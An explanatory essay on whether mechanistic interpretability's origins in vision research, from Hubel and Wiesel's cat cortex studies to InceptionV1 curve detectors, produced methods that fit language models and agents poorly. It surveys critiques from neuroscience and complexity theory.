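# Did Interpretability's Origins in Vision Research Produce Methods That Fit Language Models and Agents Poorly?

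## Detectors and hierarchies, from visual cortex to image networks

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network. A network consists of many simple numerical units joined by weights, which a training procedure adjusts in small steps until the network does its task well. Because nobody writes the finished program or labels its parts, people have to examine its units and weights to learn how it reaches its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that seeks the causal steps behind the network's behaviour.

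Around 2020, the best-known interpretability research was on networks that classify photographs, and it drew on what neuroscientists had learned about early visual cortex since the 1950s. The field has since moved largely to language models, which predict text, and to agents, which use language models to carry out tasks over many steps. Some critics suspect that researchers kept habits of thought from the earlier work that don't fit these systems. Whether they are right depends on what those habits were, which is easiest to see in the experiments they came from.

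### Single cells in the cat's cortex

When light reaches a cat's retina, the signal passes through the eye's ganglion cells to the lateral geniculate body, a relay deep in the brain, and then to the striate cortex, the first visual area of the cortex (now usually called V1). Physiologists describe a cell along this path by its receptive field, the part of the visual field, and the pattern within it, that changes the cell's firing. According to *A computational theory of visual receptive fields*, Sherrington first used the term for the area of skin where a touch could set off a reflex, and Hartline later extended it to light on the retina. Stephen Kuffler then found that a cat's ganglion cells have round fields with two opposed zones. In an "on"-centre cell, light in the middle raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it. An "off"-centre cell does the reverse.

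David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who worked in Kuffler's laboratory, tried his round spots on cells in the cortex and got no response. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that in 1958, after hours on a single cell, they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the ophthalmoscope that projected their stimuli, and the cell "went off like a machine gun". The slide's edge had cast a thin line of shadow across the retina, and the cell was responding to that line at that angle, not to the dot.

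In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) reported experiments on twenty-four cats. They lightly anaesthetized the cats, paralysed their eye muscles to keep the image still, and advanced a sharpened tungsten wire into the cortex until it picked up the impulses of one cell. They recorded several hundred cells and studied forty-five of them thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. They moved a small spot of light around and noted where it raised or lowered the cell's firing.

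The resulting maps were not round, and a common one had a long, narrow excitatory or inhibitory strip with a region of the opposite kind on either side. The effects of light added up within a region and cancelled out between opposed regions. This explains why one cell with an excitatory strip responded strongly to a vertical slit of light, one degree wide and eight degrees long, but not to the same slit turned horizontal, which covered only a little of the strip and more of the flanks. A spot covering the whole field also had no effect.

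Three years later, Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted the receptive fields of 303 cells from forty more cats into two groups. They called 233 of the cells "simple". They could map a simple cell's receptive field with small spots and use the map to predict, at least roughly, how the cell would respond to any other shape. Orientation was critical, since turning the best slit by more than five or ten degrees usually cut the response heavily or abolished it. The remaining 70 cells were "complex". Small spots gave mixed responses or none, and they had to find an effective stimulus by trying shape after shape. One such cell did not respond to round spots of any size, but responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere within its three-degree field. The counts are uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel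 studied half of the simple cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that some of these might have proved complex if studied longer. The distinction has lasted. *Learning receptive field properties of complex cells in V1* describes complex cells as responding to stripes of the right orientation over a wide range of positions of the light and dark bars, whereas a simple cell's response depends on exactly where the bars fall.

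The idea that spread furthest was an account of how simple and complex cells get their properties from the cells that excite them. If a row of geniculate cells has round "on" centres along a straight line on the retina, and all of them excite one cortical cell, a slit of light along that line excites the whole row, while a slit across it excites very few. The cortical cell therefore has a long, narrow "on" region with a definite orientation, which makes it a simple cell. If several simple cells share an orientation but have fields staggered side by side, and all of them excite one further cell, an edge of that orientation excites some of the simple cells wherever it falls in the area. Those simple cells then excite the further cell, which makes it a complex cell. The first step makes a cell more selective about its input, and the second makes it less sensitive to position while keeping the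 orientation.

Hubel and Wiesel had not observed this wiring. They said they had no direct evidence of how the cortex transforms its input, and called the schemes "obviously tentative". Some of the anatomy did fit. Cells that prefer the same orientation sit together in columns running down through the cortex, so the cells that the scheme connects are neighbours. Hubel and Wiesel also speculated that complex cells might feed a still higher-order cell that would respond to a whole form wherever it appeared. They wrote that their method, searching for a good stimulus by trial and error, risked over- or underestimating how complex the best stimulus is. Their 1959 sample may also have missed small cells and cells that stay silent until a suitable stimulus drives them.

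The diagrams spread more widely than the cautions. In 2025, the critical review *Wider Than the Sky* still described an orderly hierarchy of this sort as the prevailing model of the sensory cortices.

### From the cat to the convolutional network

Kunihiko Fukushima, a Japanese engineer, implemented the scheme in a computer program. His neocognitron of 1980 alternates two kinds of layer. "S-cells", named after simple cells, respond to a particular local pattern in the layer below. "C-cells", named after complex cells, respond when any of several S-cells for the same pattern at neighbouring positions is active. After a few such pairs of layers, the top cells respond to a whole handwritten digit, even if it is somewhat shifted or distorted. At the end of the 1980s, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network with a similar layout to read handwritten postal codes. They used backpropagation,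 a procedure that calculates whether to raise or lower each weight to reduce the error. Networks of this kind are called convolutional neural networks.

The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. An image enters as a grid of numbers with three channels, for red, green and blue. Each layer turns its input grid into a new grid with more channels, and the activity of channel k at position (x, y) is

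a_k(x, y) = max(0, b_k + Σ w_k(c, i, j) · a_c(x + i, y + j))

where the sum runs over all channels c of the layer below and over a small window of offsets (i, j), often three by three or five by five. In words: multiply each number in a small patch by a weight, add everything up, add a constant b_k, and replace a negative result with zero. That last step is the "ReLU", and without some such step a stack of layers could do no more than one layer. A positive weight excites and a negative weight inhibits. The weights do not depend on x and y, so the same detector operates at every position, and researchers often call the whole channel one neuron. Pooling layers in between keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which is roughly the job of Fukushima's C-cells. The last layer gives a score for each category.

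The first layer of a network trained on natural images reliably develops Gabor filters, even though training supplies only photographs and their categories, with no instruction to detect edges. These filters are small striped patches of weights that respond to an edge or stripe at one orientation, much as a simple cell does. In InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet), which Google researchers built in 2014 and which became the standard network for this research, the later layers also seem to act as detectors, but for increasingly complex features. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) summarizes the sequence as edges, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

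### Two ways of reading a unit

To find out what a unit in the middle of such a network responds to, researchers can run a large collection of images through the network, record the unit's activity for each, and look at the images that activate the unit most. They call these images dataset examples. The method is close to what Hubel and Wiesel did, but faster.

The other way is to make the image. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) states the problem as finding

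x* = arg max_x a(θ, x)

that is, the image x that makes the activity a of the chosen unit as large as possible while the network's weights θ stay fixed. Every operation in the network has a derivative, so one can compute how a small change to each pixel would change the unit's activity. Start from random noise, change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activity, and repeat. This is feature visualization, and no physiologist could do it to a cat in 1959.

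Without further constraints, optimizing an image to excite a unit produces fine, high-frequency patterns that excite it strongly but are meaningless and don't resemble anything real. *Feature Visualization* (2017) sorts the remedies by how strongly they push towards natural images. One remedy penalizes fine detail, though this also discourages real edges. Another shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes persist. A third restricts the search to images from a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it unclear how much of a picture came from the unit under study.

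Dataset examples and optimized images each make up for a fault in the other. Dataset examples don't separate what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. Many of the photographs that most strongly activate a certain curve-responsive neuron in InceptionV1 show clocks, and someone who saw only those might call it a clock detector. An optimized image contains only what raised the activity, but it usually shows a single extreme case, which can also mislead. For one mid-level unit, the optimized image had eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. When the researchers generated several images and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and fur texture turned out to be the better description. The dataset examples fit that description, and included a spoon of about the right colour and texture. Another unit, whose images showed cats, foxes and car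 bodies, was an early example of what people now call a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

### *Zoom In* and the curve circuit

In March 2020 a group at OpenAI turned these techniques into a research programme. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed studying networks as early biologists studied tissue, by looking very closely at small parts, and made three claims.

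They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and that a feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron can often serve as the direction, and most of their examples are single neurons, but the claim does not require this. They also claimed that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously, so someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. Their third claim, universality, was that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah compared this to the similar anatomies of different animals.

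Olah and colleagues called these claims speculative. They borrowed the format from three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their only evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that curve detectors and a couple of other low-level features had appeared in several image networks.

The curve detectors are their showpiece, and one can follow the construction from the pixels up.

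1. The first layer of InceptionV1 contains Gabor filters, each responding to an edge at one orientation and one exact position.
2. Units in the next layer add together filters of similar orientation, including pairs that are negatives of each other. The sum responds whichever side of the edge is dark and tolerates a small shift, like a complex cell.
3. The third layer joins these into short lines and very small curves.
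4. The fourth layer has early curve detectors, which respond to an arc at one orientation and, more weakly, to the arc facing the opposite way.
5. In the fifth layer, named mixed3b, there is a family of ten full curve detectors. They respond to arcs with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation, and the weak response to the opposite arc has gone.

The clearest example of reading an algorithm off the weights is the step from the early to the full curve detectors. The weights from one early detector to one full detector form a five-by-five grid. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along an arc, so the full detector adds up evidence, at each point along the curve, that a smaller curve runs in the right direction there. When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so an arc facing the wrong way suppresses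 the full detector. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) showed in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that the grid for a curve detector at another orientation is approximately the same grid rotated. The next layer uses the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes.

This is Hubel and Wiesel's diagram with the connections filled in, and here researchers can inspect those connections, which they never could in the cat. The picture is simplified, though, because the grid multiplies two sets of weights and leaves out the ReLU between them, and a long tail of smaller weights remains unexplained. The best reply to that worry comes from *Curve Circuits*, in which Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of an artificial network by hand, using only their understanding of the algorithm, and got curve neurons whose responses approximate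 the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

*Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence that a unit detects curves. Three come from the connections: how earlier units build the detector, how later units use it, and a copy of the detector made by hand. The other four are images optimized to activate the unit, dataset examples that activate it, its responses to drawn curves, and a test that rotates an image to check that one detector stops responding as its neighbour starts. Olah and colleagues note that several of these are classic methods of visual neuroscience.

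*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tests one neuron most closely, number 379 in mixed3b. Drawn curves could raise its activity up to 24 standard deviations above average. Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing how strongly the neuron had fired for each, and almost all the images that produced strong responses contained curves. But strong responses are rare. The neuron fires in about 11 percent of cases, mostly weakly, and many of the images that produced weak responses did not look like curves to him. When images were weighted by how much each level of activity adds to the neuron's average output, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total. Some of the rest are labelling errors, since closer analysis found faint curves that he had missed. The description "curve detector" is therefore well supported for the neuron's strong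 responses and somewhat less so for its weak ones.

The family of ten also had gaps at orientations that no member covered well. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found additional curve detectors that fill gaps of this kind, using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The additional detectors are items in that dictionary rather than individual neurons.

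The same style of analysis found a circuit for dog heads in later layers of InceptionV1. Over several layers, the network keeps separate sets of units for heads facing left and heads facing right, with each set inhibiting the other, and then merges them into units that respond to both. One layer also has a neuron that detects cars from windows above and wheels below, but the next layer spreads that signal over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and guessed that it lets a network represent more features than it has neurons.

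### Transformers and agents

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. This vector runs through the whole network as the residual stream, and every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. At the end, the network converts the vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

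Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a "query" vector at the current position and a "key" vector at that position and each earlier one, then scores each key by how well it lines up with the query. It then copies in a blend of information from those positions, weighted by the scores. The MLP works on one position at a time and contains the units people usually mean by a language model's neurons. Each neuron measures how far the residual stream points in a certain direction, passes the result through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the function's output, back to the stream.

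An image network's layout resembles the visual pathway by design, while a transformer's resembles it much less, if at all. Units in InceptionV1's early layers respond to a small region of the image, and that region grows with each layer. In a transformer, even the first layer's attention can draw on any part of the preceding text. Each transformer layer also adds its output to a shared stream, so a late layer can use an early layer's output without the layers in between having changed it.

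An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. Usually, the language model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software executes the command and appends the result to the text, which the model then reads before writing the next command. This can repeat hundreds of times. The model's weights stay fixed while the text changes, along with any files or websites the agent alters. InceptionV1 classifies an image in a single pass, whereas an agent's behaviour is spread over many passes and each action depends partly on things outside the network.

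### Three assumptions

Three assumptions run through the work on cats and on image networks, and one can hold any of them without the others.

One idea is that networks contain localized detectors, meaning that the activity of a single unit, or of a small group, signals one describable thing. The alternative is a population code, in which many units carry the information jointly and no single unit reveals it. In that case, a catalogue of individual units would describe only fragments of what the network represents.

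Another is hierarchical composition, in which each stage builds complex detectors out of simpler ones. If it holds, a researcher can start near the input and use what is understood about each layer to explain the next, as with the curves. If later stages also feed back into earlier ones, or if many stages do similar work in parallel, it may not be possible to explain the network in this order.

The last, about method, is that the inputs that excite a unit most reveal its job. Neuron 379 shows one way this can fail, since most of a unit's activity may be weak and have a different mix of causes from its strong activity. The inputs that excite a unit also don't show what the rest of the network does with its output. Olah and colleagues worked this out for the curve detectors by tracing their connections to the next layer, which took months of work on ten neurons.

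## Three answers to the question

Writers on whether interpretability took the wrong lessons from vision give roughly three answers. Some think the ideas taken from vision research misled the field. Others think the core ideas carry over to language models once researchers pick the right unit to study. A third group thinks the origins in vision matter little, because explaining any large network runs into the same limits. Few of them put the question in exactly these words, and several make arguments that support more than one answer.

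### The inheritance misled the field

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a historical version of this view, arguing that interpretability researchers repeated a mistake neuroscientists had already made and corrected. After Hubel and Wiesel, physiologists found cells in higher visual areas that respond to faces, and some theorists proposed that the brain represents things with "gnostic" cells, each standing for one familiar object or person. Later neuroscientists studied the information that many cells carry jointly, and then how that joint activity changes over time so that other areas can use it. Stimulation and inactivation experiments confirmed that face cells matter for seeing faces, but did not show what the cells compute.

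On this account, people who studied image networks started again from the beginning. They found units that detect objects and treated them as the mechanism. They then learned that a unit's selectivity, meaning how much more strongly it responds to one class of input than to others, is a poor guide to how much the network's performance depends on it. Hu and colleagues don't conclude that single units are always the wrong thing to study, and they cite interpretable units that do affect what a network produces. They object to the step from "this unit responds to faces" to "this unit is how the network recognizes faces". What a researcher sees also depends partly on the method of measurement, they warn, and they add five principles:

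1. Treat the choice of what to study as a hypothesis. In prefrontal cortex, researchers can still read the variables of a task from the population after leaving out the individually selective cells. Someone who looked only for selective cells would miss this.
2. Don't assume that the system uses information just because it is there. Researchers can decode the category of a picture from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people will categorize the picture.
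3. Don't confuse showing that a part matters with showing what it does. Suddenly silencing one song area in a zebra finch disrupts its singing at once, yet birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs areas downstream, so its effect doesn't isolate the job of the silenced area.
4. Work out how the parts depend on each other. When researchers briefly silence a motor-planning area in one half of a mouse's brain, its activity soon recovers, but when they silence both halves it doesn't recover in time for the movement. This suggests that either half can restore the other.
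5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, and then reconsider the original choice. If an algorithm persists across training and model size while different components carry it out, the algorithm may be a better thing to study than the components.

Most of these examples come from neuroscience, so the charge is narrower than it first appears. Hu and colleagues want interpretability to take more from neuroscience. They say the field adopted roughly the neuroscience of the 1960s without the later corrections.

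Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) had made a similar complaint about research on language models in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*. By the definition they use, a mechanistic explanation describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how the parts work together to produce a behaviour. They object that many researchers stop once they have found a part that affects the behaviour. Their main example is factual recall. Researchers had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, which suggested that editing those layers would be a good way to change a fact. Later work found that the location of the information doesn't reliably predict where an edit will work. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the researchers had guessed wrongly what the layers do, because nobody had spelled out the steps by which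 the model produces the answer.

They also think researchers often choose a level of description by precedent, for instance looking for meaning in single neurons because earlier studies found it there. Studying a model "without a priori theories", as Olah has recommended, doesn't avoid the problem. Researchers still have to decide which components to examine, how to disturb them and which behaviours to watch, and these choices contain assumptions even when nobody states them. Some neuroscientists similarly expected explanations of thought to emerge from enough detail about the connectome, the complete map of a brain's connections. Vilas and colleagues quote a critic who says these efforts "overpromised and underdelivered".

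Their remedy comes from David Marr and Tomaso Poggio, who proposed in the 1970s to explain a system at several levels at once. For factual recall, researchers would first define the task exactly, as returning an attribute (Paris) when given a subject (France) and a relation ("capital"). They would then propose a possible algorithm, such as raising the scores of everything associated with France and of everything associated with capitals, combining the scores, and picking the highest. Next they would propose building blocks that could carry this out, such as a memory that pairs patterns in the input with information to output, and look for parts of the model that could implement them. Findings at any level narrow the search at the others. For example, neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits take part in speech processing, but understood them better only after someone proposed the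 computational steps. Marr is best known for applying this approach to vision, so vision research itself contained an alternative to cataloguing detectors.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, would mostly give up trying to build explanations from small parts. They compare AI models to the weather, where a huge number of weak interactions produce patterns that no single part shows, and point out that meteorologists don't track molecules. They add that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation may preserve the general pattern, but it leaves out the unusual cases, which are often the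 dangerous ones.

The argument from size is strong against explaining a whole model and weaker against explaining one behaviour. A paragraph describes the curve detectors fairly well, and someone who wants to know why a model gave one dangerous answer may not need to understand the rest of the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that many decisions have no short explanation. Their example is a driver who can't say why they chose one parking space over the next, because countless small influences went into the choice.

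They also list five methods that raised hopes and then, in their judgement, disappointed:

- Feature visualization ran into polysemantic neurons, and when nobody hand-picks the images, many are too strange to interpret.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision, barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
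- In the language model BERT, the sentences that most excited one neuron followed a clear pattern, but in another dataset the same neuron preferred different kinds of sentence.
- In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, and these did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and Google DeepMind gave such work a lower priority.

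This list is better evidence against the methods than against their origin in vision. Researchers developed feature visualization and saliency maps for image networks, so if the methods failed there, the move to language can't be the reason. The BERT case best supports the criticism because it involves interpreting a unit by the inputs that activate it most, a habit central to the vision work. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour after losing entire layers, which suggests to them that overall organization matters more than any one component. Hendrycks helped develop representation engineering, so he is not a neutral judge of the two approaches.

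Adam Shai, an AI researcher with a background in neuroscience, thinks less of the ideas interpretability could inherit from that field. He was replying to Lee Sharkey, who holds that interpretability took nearly all its concepts from computational neuroscience and related work. Shai agreed that neuroscience has progressed slowly, but he thinks this is partly because the field never had the right framework, not only because brains are hard to experiment on. Language models provide what he calls weak evidence for this, because experiments on them are easy and researchers have had several years to try the same approach. Sharkey answered that slow progress in neuroscience doesn't show how far from current ideas researchers should search. If Shai is right, bringing interpretability up to date with neuroscience, as Hu and Vilas and their colleagues want, would not be enough.

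### The ideas carry over once researchers find the right unit

Neuroscience's slow progress is less discouraging if brains are much harder to study than artificial networks. Chris Olah argued that they are in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), which lists six practical advantages of studying artificial networks. Most of his examples come from image networks, so the advantages may not all hold for language models.

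Recording neuron activity is one method that carries over to language models. A researcher who has a model's weights can record every neuron for millions of inputs, without noise, and return later to exactly the same neurons. Outsiders can't do this with the strongest commercial models because they don't have the weights.

Intervention also carries over to language models. People can switch neurons off, hold them at a chosen level or rewrite individual weights. Olah mentions researchers who removed trees from generated images by switching off neurons, and others who made a game-playing network unable to detect one kind of enemy while leaving its other skills intact. Interventions on a language model are as easy to make but can be harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers switch off an attention head, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with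 the input.

Another advantage is that everyone can study the same network. Neuroscientists lose access to the neurons they have recorded, but Olah and his colleagues all knew that a certain unit in InceptionV1 detects cars, so they could build on one another's findings. Language models with public weights allow this too, but companies replace their leading models every few months, so shared findings soon become outdated.

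Access to the weights is less useful for understanding transformers than it was for understanding InceptionV1, a vision model. An artificial network's weights show how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, which even a complete wiring diagram of a brain might not show. Researchers could read InceptionV1's curve circuit from its weights. A transformer's weights are just as visible, but what its attention heads copy depends on the text, so the weights alone don't show which connections matter in a given case.

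The networks also differ in size. Weight sharing across the image can cut the number of distinct neurons in a convolutional network's early layers by a factor of 10,000 or more. Olah put early vision in InceptionV1 at about 1,000 neurons, few enough for people to study every one, compared with about 150 million in human V1. A transformer also reuses its weights at every position in the text, but GPT-3, from 2020, still has 96 layers with 49,152 MLP neurons each. That is about 4.7 million distinct neurons, far too many for people to study one by one.

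Feature visualization loses the most when applied to text. Olah valued it partly because an optimized image can reveal a function that nobody had thought to test. But it works by making small changes to pixels, and one word can't be changed gradually into another. Researchers can still edit a sentence and see whether a neuron's activity changes, but they need a guess about what the neuron does before they know what to edit.

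Researchers still have excellent access to language models, but they have mostly lost the two things that made image networks readable by eye: a small number of distinct units and pictures of what each unit detects.

Olah still thinks artificial networks are easier to study than brains. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee's account of the neuroscience conference Cosyne, describes a keynote in which he made this case and asked neuroscientists to help study language models. He also argued that people who can't understand these models probably can't understand the brain either. The attendee agreed, but thought Olah had misjudged an audience that mostly wants to understand animals.

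People who share Olah's optimism generally accept that single neurons caused trouble, but they disagree about what to do next. One camp replaces neurons with learned features. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's parameters to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Someone who reverse-engineers a program has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables before the instructions make sense. Similarly, someone studying a network has to divide its activity into directions that a person can understand one at a time. If the superposition hypothesis is right, those directions will usually not line up with single neurons. Researchers at Anthropic, which Olah co-founded, accordingly wrote that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". With features in place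 of neurons, most of the earlier programme can continue, including detectors, the circuits that connect them, and descriptions based on the inputs that excite them.

The other camp stays with the network's native neurons. A transformer's MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so the neurons are real steps in the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features come from a second, separately trained network. Hu and colleagues point out that such features are not the only way to divide up a model's activity. Separately trained autoencoders can produce different individual features, even where the broader subspaces they cover are similar. Neurons are the same for everyone who downloads the model, which preserves Olah's advantage of a shared object of study. But researchers then have to make sense of polysemantic neurons, probably by considering several at a time. Neither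 kind of unit will make the model understandable unless a fairly small number of them can account for a behaviour.

### The limits are general

Samuel Gershman, a neuroscientist at Harvard, thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of unit. In *Trading places*, published in The Transmitter, he describes neuroscience and machine learning swapping approaches. Neuroscientists increasingly build models to predict neural recordings, while machine-learning researchers have adopted neuroscientists' tools to explain their networks. He doubts that this swap alone will bring either field closer to understanding its networks.

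Gershman uses "explanation" to mean a prediction that still holds after someone intervenes. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might therefore use a patient's headaches to predict whether their Parkinson's symptoms have eased. But if the patient takes Tylenol, the headache goes and the relief stays, so the headache doesn't explain the relief. Finding this out requires an intervention. Interpretability researchers do intervene, but Gershman worries that interventions can also mislead. Silencing part of a network may lead researchers to attribute a function to the wrong part, and they can sometimes produce the same change in behaviour by altering weights somewhere else. A simplified description of a model may fit it on its training data but fail on new data. None of these problems depends on vision,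 and Gershman says they should trouble neuroscientists as much as anyone.

He adds that people have known for nearly a decade that neuroscience's tools can fail on circuits of only modest complexity. In the best-known demonstration, from 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor. Engineers fully understand the chip's design, but the two researchers learned little about how it works. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* fairly objects that removing part of a chip tends either to crash it or to change nothing, whereas neurons more often modify behaviour subtly, so mapping functions may be more informative in a brain. It still accepts that removing a chip's parts one after another would not reveal how the chip works.

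### Counting the experiments

Gershman also cites mathematical proofs about how many interventions a full understanding would take. The original result for brains comes from Ramaswamy's *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* (2019). He imagines an experimenter who can silence or stimulate any set of neurons in an animal and then check whether the animal still performs some behaviour. Each trial counts as one experiment. The experimenter wants to answer questions such as which is the smallest set of neurons that can produce the behaviour when all the others are silenced.

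With n neurons there are 2ⁿ possible sets, which is about a million for 20 neurons. For 300 neurons, roughly the number a small worm has, it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A problem with that many possibilities can still be easy to solve. A navigation app, for example, quickly finds the shortest of an astronomical number of routes on a road map. To show that no similarly fast method exists for circuits, Ramaswamy used a reduction, which turns any case of a known hard problem into a question about a circuit.

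Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, give a reduction for artificial networks that is easy to follow. Take a crowd in which some people know each other, and ask whether it contains k people who all know one another. Nobody has a method that answers this quickly for every crowd. Now build a four-layer network with one neuron for each person, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. Adolfi and colleagues choose the weights so that a circuit of

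k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2

neurons can reproduce the network's output if, and only if, k people in the crowd all know one another. For four people, that means 4 + 6 + 2 = 12 neurons. A fast method for finding small circuits in every network would therefore solve the crowd problem too, along with hundreds of other problems that have resisted fast solutions for decades.

Such a method would imply P = NP, meaning that whenever people can check a solution quickly, they can also find one quickly. Almost no computer scientist believes this, though nobody has disproved it. Ramaswamy concludes that the number of experiments must grow exponentially unless P = NP. But P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial growth, such as n² or n³. Concluding that the growth is exponential requires a stronger assumption, which is also widely accepted. Even without that assumption, the number of experiments would soon become too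 large to run.

For an artificial network, the proofs concern the number of computational steps and already assume complete access to the neurons and weights, so Olah's advantages don't get around them. Adolfi and colleagues were responding to this sort of optimism, and wrote that access might even be "a distraction". Access does remove another obstacle that Ramaswamy describes. Most of the animals he considered have more neurons than seconds to live, so at one experiment per second, nobody could test each neuron even once. Artificial networks have no lifespan to limit testing, and computers can test their neurons very quickly.

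Much depends on exactly what one asks. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, sorted many questions about networks that consist only of MLP layers:

| What the researcher wants to find | How hard it is in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Neurons that fire above a threshold for one set of inputs and below it for another | Easy (polynomial time) |
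| A circuit that reproduces the output for one input, plus one neuron it can't do without | Easy (polynomial time) |
| A circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output for one input | NP-complete |
| A circuit of at most a given size that reproduces the output for every input | Probably harder still |
| A set of at most a given size whose removal changes the output for one input | NP-complete |
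| The smallest circuit that reproduces the output, or a good approximation to it | No efficient method in any of the five senses of "approximate" they tested |

The top row is a search for detectors, or "gnostic neurons", and it remains easy even if the neurons must also affect behaviour. This suggests that one reason researchers have found so many detectors is that this is one of the easiest questions to answer about a network. Researchers can answer it correctly and still learn little about how the network combines its units to produce a behaviour.

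The term "smallest circuit" also needs care, as a toy example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components. The first component computes x₂, the second and third both compute x₁, the fourth and fifth both compute x₁ ⊕ x₂, which is 1 only when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and the sixth always gives 0. The network combines all six outputs with ⊕, and because the duplicates cancel, the result is x₂.

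Components one to five together give the right answer, and removing the first breaks them, so they form a circuit with at least one essential component. The other four are unnecessary. Components one, two and three meet a stricter standard, because removing any single one gives a wrong answer. But removing two and three together leaves component one, which is correct by itself. Components two and four also work as a pair, since x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂, and neither works alone. That pair shares nothing with the smallest circuit, which is component one. Two researchers could therefore each find a correct circuit with no unnecessary components and disagree completely about where the computation happens.

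Weaker standards require far fewer checks. In a network with a million components, finding a circuit with one part known to be essential takes on the order of 20 checks. Finding a circuit in which every part is essential may take up to about a trillion, which is still far fewer than 2 to the power of a million.

These are all worst-case results, which show that no method can be both fast and correct on every possible network. The proofs use networks built to encode puzzles, so they don't show that a network trained on photographs or text is also hard. Ramaswamy says so, though it worries him that the hard circuits look rather simple. In their 2025 paper, Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, but think the experiments so far suggest otherwise. They also note that software often solves NP-complete problems well in practice, and they leave open whether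 the search gets easier if a circuit only has to reproduce the output approximately.

The proofs support Gershman in one respect, because they apply to networks of any origin. But this also means that if detector methods work well on image networks and badly on language models, worst-case complexity can't explain the difference.

### Where the answers part

Vision research can be to blame for a poor fit only if interpretability took its methods from there. Olah's comparison with compiled programs suggests another source, and switching off part of a system to see what happens is an ordinary experiment in almost any science. If interpretability researchers would have arrived at the same methods anyway, it matters little that some of them started with vision models.

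If the methods had worked on image networks and then failed on language models, that would be good evidence of a poor fit. Hendrycks and Hiscott think feature visualization disappointed even on images. That would suggest a fault in the method itself, which would support Gershman's case more than theirs. The curve circuit is the best evidence against them, but it covers a tiny part of one network.

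The optimists' view requires that language models contain detectors that matter, whether as neurons or as learned features, but not that these detectors form neat stages. A transformer could contain thousands of meaningful features without building complex ones from simple ones layer by layer. Vision research would then have been a good guide to the units but not to how they fit together.

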